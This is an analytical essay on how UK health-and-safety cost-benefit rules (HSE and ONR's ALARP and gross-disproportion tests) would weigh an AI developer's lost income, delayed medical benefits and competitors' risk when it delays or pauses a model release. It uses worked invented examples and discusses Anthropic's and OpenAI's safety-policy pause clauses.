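In this invented example, a new model would bring in £40 million a week more than the developer's existing model, and delaying it would save £24 million a week in computing costs. Each week of delay therefore costs the developer £16 million. That is a margin of 40%, about what Anthropic projected in December 2025, according to Sevilla and colleagues. The developer plans to sell the model for one year and delays its release by ten weeks to install a safeguard.

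If the developer will retire the model on a fixed date, it loses ten weeks of profit:

10 × £16 million = £160 million

If the model's service life moves with the release, the developer still sells it for a full year. It receives nothing in the first ten weeks, but earns the same £160 million in ten extra weeks at the end, about a year later than planned. It may then count only the interest:

£160 million × 3.5% × 1 year = £5.6 million

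The 3.5% rate comes from HSE's checklist, which gives it as a 2003 figure. HSE attributes the rate to the Treasury in its separate principles for cost-benefit analysis. HSE treats it as the minimum for discounting future costs, since a lower rate would make a measure with large future costs look more expensive. For deferred income, however, a higher rate increases the sacrifice. HSE's checklist sets no maximum, so a developer whose investors expect 10% or 20% a year could argue for one of those rates.

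| What happens to the model | Interest rate | Loss the developer may count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released late, retired on the original date | None | £160 million |
| Released late, sold for a full year | 3.5% | £5.6 million |
| Released late, sold for a full year | 10% | £16 million |
| Released late, sold for a full year | 20% | £32 million |
| Never released | None | £832 million |

Even at a 20% interest rate, the deferred loss is only a fifth of the loss with a fixed retirement date, so the rate matters much less than how the income is classified. An open-ended pause is harder to classify than a ten-week delay because, without a release date, the developer cannot tell whether its loss will be closer to £5.6 million or £832 million.

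The deferred figures could be higher. HSE also allows for operating costs, and a support team costing £1 million a week would add £10 million if the developer had to keep it for ten extra weeks, more than the interest at 3.5%. If the model would have sold for two years, the income would arrive two years late and the interest would double to £11.2 million. The developer might also keep the model on sale for its full year by postponing its successor. The successor's income would then arrive late too, and each further delayed model would add another £5.6 million on the same figures.

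The £160 million is also approximate, because it assumes steady sales. If competitors' launch dates stayed the same, the delay would remove the earliest weeks of sales, when the model was furthest ahead. If those weeks would have earned twice the average, the loss would be £320 million. The safeguard might also save the developer money by preventing an emergency. Suppose that without it there was a 1 in 10 chance of having to withdraw the model for four weeks. The developer would then have to deduct the expected saving of £6.4 million from its loss.

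### Evidence a regulator could demand

ONR already deals with a similar argument from operators of ageing nuclear facilities, who may claim that an upgrade is not worth making because the facility will soon close. ONR may accept this if the end of the facility's life is "irrevocably fixed", typically no more than ten years away. A regulator could apply the same standard to a developer and treat income as lost only if the developer shows that it cannot realistically move the model's end date.

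A published shutdown date would be weak evidence, because the developer can change it. Kim notes that in early March 2026 Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June. Release plans and revenue forecasts written before the safety problem arose would be more convincing, because the developer then had no reason to make a delay look expensive. The regulator could also ask for weekly income from earlier models. If income fell sharply whenever a competitor launched, that would support the claim that a model stops earning at a time that doesn't depend on when it was released. If income fell only when the developer launched its own successor, the regulator would need to know whether the developer could delay the successor too. Earlier delays would be the best test, since they would show whether a late model retired on its original date or stayed on sale longer.

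The developer also could not count its income as lost while treating the model's harm as only postponed. If the retirement date is fixed, a ten-week delay prevents ten weeks of whatever harm the model would have caused, and this counts as a benefit of the delay.

The evidence may still not settle how to classify the income, and in the example the two classifications give figures that differ by a factor of almost 29. Because the burden of proof is on the dutyholder, a developer relying on the £160 million figure would have to prove that the retirement date was fixed. Otherwise a regulator could reasonably use £5.6 million, plus any operating costs the developer could justify.

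## Do delayed medical and scientific benefits count?

Under current guidance, a developer that holds back a model generally cannot count the medical and scientific benefits other people miss as costs. Suppose hospital researchers would have used the model to find a treatment ten weeks sooner. The patients' loss may be far larger than the developer's, but HSE and ONR let a dutyholder weigh only its own sacrifice against a risk. Some of the public's benefit still counts through the prices customers pay, and HSE's rule on safety measures that move risk from one group to another may allow a little more to count. Ministers and licensing bodies do weigh such benefits openly, but under different laws.

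### Whose losses count

HSE counts only the dutyholder's own costs, which leaves out the public's losses. ONR treats any sacrifice outside the dutyholder's undertaking as invalid. For example, if a decision at one nuclear site obliges a neighbouring site to spend money controlling the resulting risk, the first site's operator cannot include that spending in its ALARP argument. ONR allows a joint argument only if the same company operates both sites.

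On that reasoning, a hospital's cost of waiting for a model is the hospital's cost, not the developer's. A developer that also ran a drug research business within the same company could probably count that business's lost profit, but not the health benefits lost by patients its drugs would have treated.

On the other side of the comparison, HSE counts every reduction in risk to workers, the public and the wider community as a benefit of the safety measure, and ONR also counts avoided clean-up costs and other social and economic harm beyond the site. If a pause would spare the public £1 million of harm and deprive it of £1 million of better health care, the developer must count all of the avoided harm and multiply it by the disproportion factor, but counts none of the lost health care. The guidance requires this asymmetry, but that doesn't settle whether it is right.

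The exclusion is the regulators' reading of the law, and a court could take a different view. Asquith's definition in Edwards refers to the sacrifice of money, time or trouble involved in averting the risk. It does not expressly specify whose sacrifice counts, although he pictured the mine owner doing the weighing. HSE's guidance also carries a little less weight because HSE now describes its 2001 guidelines for inspectors as historical. ONR's guide is better evidence of current thinking because it dates from October 2025 and covers the point explicitly.

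### The part that customers pay for

A developer may count lost income, which reflects some of a model's value to the public. Suppose a hospital would pay £40,000 a week for a model that saves staff time and improves treatment, gains worth £200,000 a week to the hospital and its patients. A ten-week delay costs the developer £400,000 in revenue, less what it saves on computing. The hospital and its patients also lose £1.6 million in value beyond what the hospital would have paid, which the developer cannot count.

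The gap is probably wider for scientific research. Once scientists publish a discovery, anyone can use it, including patients decades later who never pay the developer anything. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. An AI developer's share could be quite different from this economy-wide average, but the estimate suggests that lost profit is a poor guide to what the public loses.

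If a regulator counted the public's benefits in full, it would have to stop counting the revenue separately. The £2 million that the hospital and its patients would have gained before paying for the model already includes the £400,000, so adding the two figures would count the revenue twice.

### What ONR considers after the ALARP judgement

ONR can consider some wider consequences, but only after deciding whether the dutyholder has met its legal duty. Under ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), inspectors first judge whether the risk is ALARP, looking only at factors within the dutyholder's control. If the risk is ALARP, ONR would normally grant permission or take no further action.

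If the dutyholder has fallen short, inspectors consider how serious the shortfall is, along with what ONR calls dutyholder factors and strategic factors. Dutyholder factors, such as a poor safety record, can only make ONR's response stricter. Strategic factors can make it stricter or more lenient. They include government policy, the public interest, the protection of vulnerable groups such as children and hospital patients, and the balance of risk between sites. ONR's example is that delaying an activity at one site could increase the risk at another, a risk the first site's operator cannot control. For such reasons, ONR may permit an activity even though the operator has not shown that its risk is ALARP.

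ONR also excludes what it calls wider national factors from both steps, such as national defence, the need for decarbonisation, and "keeping the lights on". It currently understands that it has neither the legal authority nor the knowledge to judge them. Operators sometimes include such arguments in their safety cases (the structured arguments they submit to show that a plant is safe) under names such as "global ALARP" or "holistic ALARP". ONR says most of these arguments fall outside the 1974 Act and should not be in an ALARP case.

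The closest nuclear parallel to a delayed treatment is the harm from burning gas while a reactor is late. John Fingleton (2025), who led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, calculates in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could generate about 12 terawatt-hours a year. Generating that from gas would emit about 4.8 million tonnes of carbon, so a ten-week delay would add about 0.9 million tonnes. Fingleton notes that emissions from burning gas significantly affect people's health, but that regulators cannot consider this in individual decisions.

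A regulator that applied ONR's approach to AI would probably treat a delayed cure in the same way. Its benefits would reach a large, unidentified group of people through the work of many others, as the benefits of cleaner air do. Patients at a particular hospital that already depends on a model look more like the people at ONR's second site, so the regulator could perhaps consider them as a strategic factor. But that would come too late to help the developer show that it had complied with the law.

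ONR can do this because it grants permission for activities on nuclear sites. No regulator in Britain has a similar power over the release of AI models, so the nearest equivalent would be a decision whether to prosecute the developer. In England and Wales, a prosecution must be in the public interest. A prosecutor might decide not to bring a case because of a model's medical benefits, but those benefits would not make the release lawful.

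### The "trouble" exception

Fingleton writes that the ALARP principle does not explicitly include wider benefits to society, but that regulators have sometimes considered them under the term "trouble" when judging, for example, whether a nuclear plant should continue to operate. The term comes from Asquith's list of money, time and trouble.

Fingleton names no plant, regulator or date, so it is hard to tell how far the exception went. The regulators may have counted the public's loss of electricity, or only the operator's difficulty in shutting down. ONR's own use of the word is narrower. ONR doesn't count affordability, but it accepts that problems with prioritising work, or with having the means to do it, can sometimes count as time or trouble. If shutting a facility down would not make it safer, ONR could let it continue on safety grounds alone, without considering any benefit to the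 public.

Judges have been more willing to weigh public benefits in negligence cases. In *Daborn v Bath Tramways* (1946), the Court of Appeal held that a wartime ambulance driver was not negligent in driving a left-hand-drive vehicle, even though the vehicle made it harder for her to signal a right turn. Asquith, who defined the gross disproportion test three years later, said that an important enough purpose can justify an abnormal risk. He observed that limiting every train to five miles an hour would reduce accidents but slow national life intolerably.

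The Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954). A firefighter lost his claim after he was injured by a heavy jack, which his crew was carrying on a lorry not equipped for it as they hurried to free a trapped woman. Lord Justice Denning thought the firefighter would have won against a commercial employer if there had been no emergency, because saving a life justifies risks that making a profit does not.

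Denning's distinction would probably not help an AI developer. The developer could argue that its model will save lives, but most customers would use the model for other things, and the developer would sell it for profit. The argument would be stronger if the developer were releasing a specialised model to help contain an epidemic. Neither judgment interprets the 1974 Act, so they offer a developer an analogy at most.

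### Safety measures that move risk

A safety measure can protect one group of people while endangering another. If a company stores a hazardous chemical in drums instead of one large tank, for example, its neighbours are safer but the workers who change the drums are in more danger. In its withdrawn circular on ALARP decisions, HSE told inspectors to subtract the added risk from the measure's benefit, but only to the extent that the dutyholder controls that risk.

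ONR's current guidance contains a looser version of the same idea. ONR expects operators to consider whether a safety measure could create new or different risks, and to account for all risks to everyone affected when choosing the safest reasonably practicable option.

This rule is the most promising route for medical benefits because of where the added risk goes in the calculation. It reduces the safety benefit before the disproportion factor multiplies it:

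cost of the measure ÷ (value of risk removed − value of risk added) > disproportion factor

The effect is large in the earlier invented example, in which a ten-week delay costs the developer £160 million if the model's retirement date is fixed. Suppose the delay prevents £100 million of expected harm but leaves patients £90 million worse off because they wait longer for treatment. With a disproportion factor of 10, whether the test requires the delay depends on how the developer is allowed to treat the patients' loss.

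| Treatment of the patients' £90 million | Cost | Net safety benefit | Cost ÷ benefit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored | £160 million | £100 million | 1.6 | Must delay |
| Added to the sacrifice | £250 million | £100 million | 2.5 | Must delay |
| One tenth subtracted as added risk | £160 million | £91 million | 1.8 | Must delay |
| All subtracted as added risk | £160 million | £10 million | 16 | May release |

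For the developer, subtracting £1 of added risk has the same effect as adding £10 of cost. It could release the model on time if it could subtract more than £84 million. If its income is only deferred, and the delay costs it £5.6 million, it would have to subtract more than £99 million. A developer with a credible medical argument would therefore gain much more by presenting the patients' loss as a risk than as a cost. To do so, it would have to show that the delay adds to the patients' risk and that the developer controls that risk.

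### Speed restrictions after the Hatfield crash

The railways provide an example of a safety measure that may have moved risk elsewhere. On 17 October 2000, a cracked rail broke under a high-speed train near Hatfield, north of London. The train derailed, killing four people and injuring more than 70. Railtrack, which owned the track, looked for similar cracks across the network and imposed more than a thousand emergency speed restrictions. Journeys became slow and unreliable for months, and some passengers may have driven instead.

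Car travel causes roughly 3 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres and train travel roughly 0.3, so each billion passenger-kilometres that moved from rail to road would cause about 2.7 extra deaths. Britain's railways carried just under 40 billion passenger-kilometres a year at the time. If 4% of a year's travel, or about 1.5 billion passenger-kilometres, had switched to road, the extra deaths would have matched the four deaths at Hatfield.

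That calculation probably overstates the effect, because many long-distance drivers use motorways, which are much safer per kilometre than other roads, and some passengers will have stayed at home. The result should also be compared with the number of people the speed restrictions saved by preventing another derailment, not with the number killed at Hatfield. Railtrack would have needed to estimate the number saved, which depended on how many other rails were close to breaking.

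Even with a good estimate of the road deaths, Railtrack probably could not have subtracted many of them under HSE's rule, because it controlled the speed of the trains but not the roads, other drivers or passengers' decisions to drive. In HSE's example of the drums, by contrast, the company employs the workers and organises the work that endangers them. If Railtrack's control of the speed restrictions counted as control over the deaths of passengers who switched to cars because of them, a dutyholder would control every consequence of every measure it chose, and HSE's limit would exclude nothing.

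Fingleton finds a similar gap in the nuclear sector, where one operator's actions can affect another's safety. For example, delaying safety improvements at a dockyard could affect safe operations at sea. Each operator has to reduce only the risks it controls, and nobody has an overall duty to keep the combined risk as low as reasonably practicable.

### Is an untreated disease an added risk?

The case for counting a patient's wait for a treatment is weaker than the case for counting the risk to the Hatfield passengers. The speed restrictions led some passengers to travel by road instead of by train, whereas delaying a model leaves the patient with the same disease and the same treatments as before. HSE also requires a dutyholder to address only the risks from its own work activities, and an AI developer's work did not cause the patient's disease. On this view, the delay fails to remove an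 existing risk but adds no new one to subtract from its safety benefit.

A developer could object that this depends on the starting point. Compared with releasing the model with the usual safeguards, delaying it prevents its harms but also withholds its treatments. It seems inconsistent to credit the delay with preventing harm but say it takes nothing from patients because they never had the model.

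The objection shows that the delay leaves patients worse off. But their disease exists whether or not the developer does anything, whereas the harms that the delay prevents would have come from the developer's model. The 1974 Act places duties on employers because their work can endanger people, so this difference in the source of the risk probably decides whether the delayed benefits count.

ONR says dutyholders may have to consider risks from sources outside their undertaking if they can act to reduce them. A developer could use this to argue that disease is such a risk, since releasing the model would reduce it. But ONR more likely means outside events that threaten people through the plant, such as a flood or an explosion next door. The developer would also dislike having disease count as a risk under the Act, because it might then have to do everything reasonably practicable to reduce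 disease, which could include selling hospitals its models at a low price.

The developer's limited control is a further obstacle. The developer decides when researchers get the model, but the researchers decide what to study with it. Other companies then run the clinical trials, regulators approve the drug, and doctors prescribe it. HSE gives no method for working out what share of such a risk one company controls, and the table above shows how much depends on that share.

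Medical benefits have a better claim in two situations. In the first, a hospital already uses the model, for instance to decide which scans a doctor should read first, and may have reorganised its staff around it. If the developer suddenly withdraws the model, an urgent scan could go unread. Because the withdrawal would have created that danger, the developer could probably subtract some of the added risk from the safety benefit of withdrawing. But the developer controls how much notice it gives, so it could count only the risk that would remain after reasonable steps to avoid it, such as keeping the hospital's access open for a few months.

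The claim is even stronger if the delay keeps the developer's own older, more dangerous model in use. If wrong medical advice causes £3 million of harm a week with the existing model and would cause £1 million with the new one, a ten-week delay would add £20 million of harm. The developer could subtract all of this from the delay's safety benefit, unless it could reduce the harm more simply, perhaps by stopping the old model from advising on drug doses.

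ONR follows similar reasoning for old nuclear waste stores. These facilities deteriorate, so the risk increases while the operator waits to empty them. ONR may therefore accept simpler engineering that the operator can install quickly, and even a short period of risk above ONR's usual limits, though not above legal limits. Delay counts as a danger here because the waste and the building belong to the operator.

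Scientific benefits that have no effect on health cannot be counted in this way. HSE is concerned only with risks to people, so a delayed discovery in astronomy is not a risk to subtract. The developer could count it only as lost fees from astronomers.

### How ministers weigh public benefits

The exclusion applies to the dutyholder's decision about a safety measure. Whether the activity's benefits make its risk tolerable is a separate judgement, and HSE leaves part of it to ministers. Fingleton quotes HSE's 2001 document *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which describes it as "quite proper for Government (as opposed to HSE)" to consider such matters. On that basis, he thinks the government should take the health effects of burning gas into account when it decides how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

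*Reforming nuclear regulation* (Innovation News Network, 2026) reports that the government has accepted all of Fingleton's recommendations, including one that the government itself should define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some clarifications on risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

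Radiation law has a separate step for weighing benefits, called justification. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie the law in most countries, says nobody should adopt a practice that exposes people to radiation unless it produces a net benefit. In Britain, the *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* give this decision to a "justifying authority", which for nuclear power is the energy secretary. The authority compares the economic, social and other benefits of a new type of practice with the harm it may do to health.

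The applicant has to make the case for the practice, and the authority consults safety and health bodies before deciding. In 2010, the energy secretary decided that two reactor designs were justified, including the one now being built at Hinkley Point C. The benefits included low-carbon electricity and a more secure energy supply, both of which ONR must ignore in its own decisions. Parliament then approved the decisions as regulations.

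Justification happens once for each type of practice. After that, the operator must keep doses as low as reasonably practicable and within the legal limits, and it cannot cite the country's need for electricity as a reason to leave out a filter. Under the same approach to AI, a minister would decide whether the benefits of a type of model justified its risks. The developer would then have to take every reasonably practicable precaution, including a delay, and could not raise those benefits again. Fingleton recommends dropping the justification step for new light-water reactors, the most common kind of nuclear reactor, because he thinks other stages of regulation already serve its purpose.

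Benefits also count when doctors use radiation on individual patients. Before a patient has a CT scan, for instance, a qualified practitioner has to judge that the scan's expected benefit outweighs the harm from the dose.

### How medicines regulators weigh benefits and delay

Under the *Human Medicines Regulations 2012*, a company must show that each medicine works, that its positive effects outweigh the risks to patients and the public, and that the company can make it to a consistent quality. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether to approve it on behalf of ministers, with advice from an independent expert committee, the Commission on Human Medicines. The MHRA does not consider the company's lost sales.

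The MHRA can also take into account what patients lose by waiting. A company may apply for a conditional licence if its medicine meets a need that existing treatments do not and the full trial results are not yet ready. The MHRA then considers whether the benefit of having the medicine now outweighs the risk of knowing less about it. The company has to supply the missing evidence later. In an emergency, the regulations also allow the temporary supply of an unlicensed medicine. The MHRA used this power in December 2020 to authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19.

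The MHRA can make this comparison because it has trial results for a particular medicine and group of patients. An AI developer wants to make the same comparison when it says a delay will lead to deaths, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually has only a forecast that researchers will use it to find something useful. To make the comparison, it would have to identify treatments that the delay would hold back, and show that researchers could not have made the same progress with the models already on sale.

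British law already weighs benefits in this way for some AI products. Software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating patients is a medical device, and the maker must show that its risks are acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients. If a company builds a cancer-screening tool on a new general-purpose model, the tool's benefits would count when the tool is assessed, but not when the model's developer decides whether the model is ready for release, unless the developer also sold the model for medical use.

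## Does losing ground to competitors count?

If a delay drives customers to a competitor, the developer can count the profit it permanently loses. It generally cannot count a weaker position in the race to build later models, because HSE accepts only costs that the dutyholder can tie to the safety measure. Developers often also argue that if they pause, a less careful company will take the lead and total risk will rise. That argument concerns risk rather than sacrifice, and ONR lets dutyholders consider only risks within their control or influence. Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless written versions of the argument into their safety policies.

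### Lost customers and lost position

HSE's cost-benefit checklist mentions market share only as something a company may lose after a major accident, along with its reputation, share price and customer base. HSE would not require a dutyholder to consider these losses, but notes that they often influence decisions to invest in safer technology. In this context, the prospect of losing market share favours taking a precaution.

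The checklist does not forbid a dutyholder from counting customers it loses because of a precaution. The ordinary rules therefore apply, so the loss must be the developer's own, necessary to the measure and impossible to recover. In the earlier example, a ten-week delay costs £160 million if the retirement date is fixed. Suppose that customers worth £2 million a week sign with a competitor during the delay and never return. The developer then loses that profit for the remaining 42 weeks of the model's life as well:

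£160 million + (42 × £2 million) = £244 million

If those customers come back ten weeks after the release, the extra loss is only £20 million. If the retirement date moves back with the release, nearly all the loss comes from the departed customers, who cost the developer £104 million over a full year of sales, compared with about £5 million in interest on the delayed income. The developer would need evidence that customers leave for good, such as the length of competitors' contracts or what happened after earlier delays.

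A fall in the share price adds nothing to this figure. It affects shareholders and mostly reflects investors' expectations of the same lost profit, so adding it would count the loss twice.

Losing the lead in AI development is harder to classify. A developer might claim that a ten-week delay makes it 10 percentage points more likely to miss out on the next generation of models, which would have earned it £5 billion. That would add £500 million to the sacrifice, about twice the loss from the delayed model itself, but both figures are guesses. HSE expects dutyholders to justify their conversions into money and show that the costs relate only to the safety measure. The next model's success also depends on the developer's research, its hiring and its competitors' mistakes, and a developer that falls behind may catch up. A specific lost opportunity is easier to classify. If a government were choosing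 a supplier for three years and the delay made the developer miss the deadline, the expected profit from that contract would be lost income.

A developer that counts customers lost through a pause should also count those it would lose through an accident, since both affect its market share. If releasing without the safeguard carried a 1 in 10 chance of an incident that drove away £300 million of business, the delay would save £30 million on average. The developer should deduct that saving from the cost of the delay, although HSE would not insist on it.

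### Why a common standard protects careful firms

ONR holds every dutyholder to the same standard whatever its size, resources or influence, and ignores whether it can afford a measure. This stops companies from gaining an advantage by skipping safety measures they can't afford, though it can look harsh on a small developer.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing. The developer in the example spends £24 million a week on computing, so the same overhead would cost it £4.8 million a week and cut its weekly profit from £16 million to £11.2 million. If a regulator excused a struggling competitor from monitoring, that competitor could charge lower prices and take the careful developer's customers. The careful developer would then have a reason to drop its own monitoring.

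The same problem would arise if a developer could justify not pausing because its competitors hadn't paused. Each could point to the others, and none would have to stop. HSE's rules on lost income don't completely avoid this. A developer in a close race loses more customers by waiting than one with no competitors, so its sacrifice is larger, and it might only have to accept a shorter delay for the same risk.

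A common standard also protects careful firms only from competitors that have to meet it. A foreign company with no operations in Britain may fall outside the 1974 Act even if British people use its model. The Act can therefore equalise the cost of safety between two London developers, but not between one in London and one in Shanghai.

### Does a rival's carelessness count as a risk?

A developer that says pausing would let a less careful company take the lead is making a claim about risk transfer, like the claims about patients and rail passengers. It would want to subtract the competitor's added risk from the pause's safety benefit.

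ONR's rules make it difficult to count losing ground to competitors, because a competitor decides for itself what to train, when to release it and how well to protect it. A developer could reply that ONR also includes risks that a dutyholder can influence, and that the developer's release dates affect its competitors' plans. But if a competitor's lead were a risk that the developer had to reduce, the developer might have a legal duty to release quickly and stay ahead, and it would be strange for a court to read such a duty into a safety law. A competitor operating in Britain also has its own duty under section 3, and the obvious response to its carelessness is to enforce that duty.

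Even if a court considered competitors, HSE limits the assessment to the matters the legislation covers. The danger that a competitor's model would help someone make a biological weapon could count, but the danger that the competitor would gain political influence or control of an industry would not.

A regulator that followed ONR's approach would have more freedom because it could treat the competitor's risk as a strategic factor. It could be more lenient towards a careful developer because a careless one was close behind, but its leniency would not show that the careful developer had met its duty.

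### How large would the added risk have to be?

If a court accepted the argument in principle, the developer would still have to put a size on the added risk. A simple estimate needs the share of the model's use that would move to a competitor during the pause, and the harm the competitor's model causes compared with the developer's own model for the same use:

net harm prevented = harm from own model × (1 − share that moves × relative harm)

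In the running example, the pause would prevent £100 million of harm from the developer's own model and cost the developer £160 million. The disproportion factor is 10.

| Share of use that moves | Competitor's harm relative to own model | Net harm prevented | Cost ÷ benefit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not relevant | £100 million | 1.6 | Must delay |
| 30% | Equal | £70 million | 2.3 | Must delay |
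| 30% | Twice as much | £40 million | 4 | Must delay |
| 45% | Twice as much | £10 million | 16 | May release |
| 60% | Twice as much | −£20 million | None | Pause increases total harm |

Showing that a competitor is more dangerous is therefore not enough. If the competitor were twice as harmful, the developer would have to delay unless more than 42% of the use moved to that competitor. Records of earlier delays could help estimate that share. Running different companies' models through the same tests, with their safeguards on, could help estimate relative harm.

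The formula suits harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but not harms for which one source is enough. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one poorly guarded model, whatever its market share. If such a model is already on sale, withholding another equally capable one prevents little of that harm. This argument is better than one based on a forecast that a competitor will take the lead, because the developer can test a model that already exists. It also concerns how much risk the pause removes, which the developer has to estimate for any ALARP comparison.

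### What the argument assumes about rivals

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months. Many people worried about misuse see the developers of these models as the least careful competitors, because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. But a ten-week delay is shorter than four months, so on average open-weight models would not have caught up with the delayed model by the time it came out.

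The median leader on Epoch AI's index held its place for only about seven weeks, so a ten-week delay would probably give the lead to another large developer. The effect on risk would depend on how careful that developer was. If the pause lasted more than four months, people could by then download a model about as capable as the one being withheld. Extending the pause further would add little protection against harms that require access to only one such model.

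The four-month figure describes general ability and may not hold for a particular dangerous skill. It also comes from a period when the leading companies kept releasing models. If developers of open-weight models learn from those releases, for instance by training on their outputs, a pause by the leading companies could slow those developers too.

The argument also depends on the assumption that competitors would not pause, and events in 2026 cast some doubt on that. OpenAI described its September training pause as competitively costly, according to the Greek technology news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic delayed initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incidents. Neither company had to know that the other would stop before stopping itself. But OpenAI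 also complained that it must make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, and two pauses do not show that every competitor would do the same.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, originally included a commitment to pause that did not depend on what competitors did. PC Gamer quotes an early version under which the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the commitment covered both development and deployment.

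Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. It gives its reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

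Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. The first situation is when Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay as needed to match their protection.

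Neither promise covers a close race with careless competitors, which is where Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Even when Anthropic leads, if the lead in highly capable models changed hands as often as the lead on Epoch AI's index, the promise could lapse within weeks, whether or not Anthropic had contained the risk. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

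Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safety measure that is much better than its own and would cost it no more than it cost the competitor. In one way this goes beyond HSE's approach to good practice, under which a few unusually careful firms do not raise the standard for everyone. But Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while it catches up, and the UK test could require a delay if it were reasonably practicable.

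Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its best judgement. Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, a developer that could not show how careful its competitors were would fail to prove its defence.

### OpenAI's adjustable safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) also takes riskier competitors into account, but it contains no promise to pause that depends on a lead. OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities and no comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that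 claim.

OpenAI applies this clause only after a competitor has released a model, so it is closer to the stronger argument about models already on sale. OpenAI also considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient, even if it makes no formal adjustment.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) analyses which actions the framework demands, encourages or merely allows, and reaches the conclusion in its title. That distinction matters for the competitor clause because, although the conditions are fairly strict, OpenAI's leaders decide whether the company has met them, whereas under the UK test a court could decide for itself.

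OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. At the start of September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement, so the clause appears to have been in force when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### A pause that everyone takes

If all the leading developers paused for the same period, none would lose ground to the others. Under HSE's rules, most of the income that would have been lost would also count as deferred, because a model's sales often end when a better one arrives, and a joint pause would postpone the better one too. In the running example, the sacrifice could fall from £244 million to about £5.6 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to accept the delay if it prevented about £0.6 million of harm, instead of about £24 million.

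The public would lose more from a joint pause than from one company's. If one developer stops, its customers can buy a competitor's new model, but if all of them stop, nobody gets a better one. HSE's rules leave out most of that loss, so a joint pause could have the lowest cost to developers under the test even though the public would lose the most from it.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally (ANI, September 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*). Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the one step that did not depend on its competitors slowing down.

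*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already raised a joint voluntary pause with his staff, but that agreement with competitors might be difficult. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (2026), Altman then suggested to Oreskovic that a coordinated plan might come soon.

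Competition law is one obstacle to coordination between the large laboratories. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that lawyers have warned such coordination could count as an illegal restriction of output in the United States. Amodei suggested that the American government consider an exemption for safety work, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought none was necessary. A legal requirement to pause would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement.

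Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objects that the leading laboratories could use calls for stricter safety to preserve their lead and write the rules for everyone else. His concern is reasonable, because a joint pause that stopped smaller companies from catching up would protect the leaders' market share. A leader would have to deduct any such gain from its sacrifice. But if smaller companies could carry on, the leaders would lose ground, and after about four months open-weight models might match the models the leaders were withholding.

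President Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks it would let China get ahead. This is the argument about careless competitors applied to countries. A British developer could not use it in an ALARP case, because ONR leaves out wider factors such as national defence.

A joint pause also needs a way to check that everyone has stopped. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards so that companies taking more precautions would not suffer for it. OpenAI would set capability limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom notes that OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, which outsiders cannot verify. It adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories.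 OpenAI also left open how anyone would enforce the limits. Without reliable checks, a developer that stopped could not show that its competitors had stopped too, and would struggle to prove whether its income was lost or only deferred.

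## How far do the counting rules change the result?

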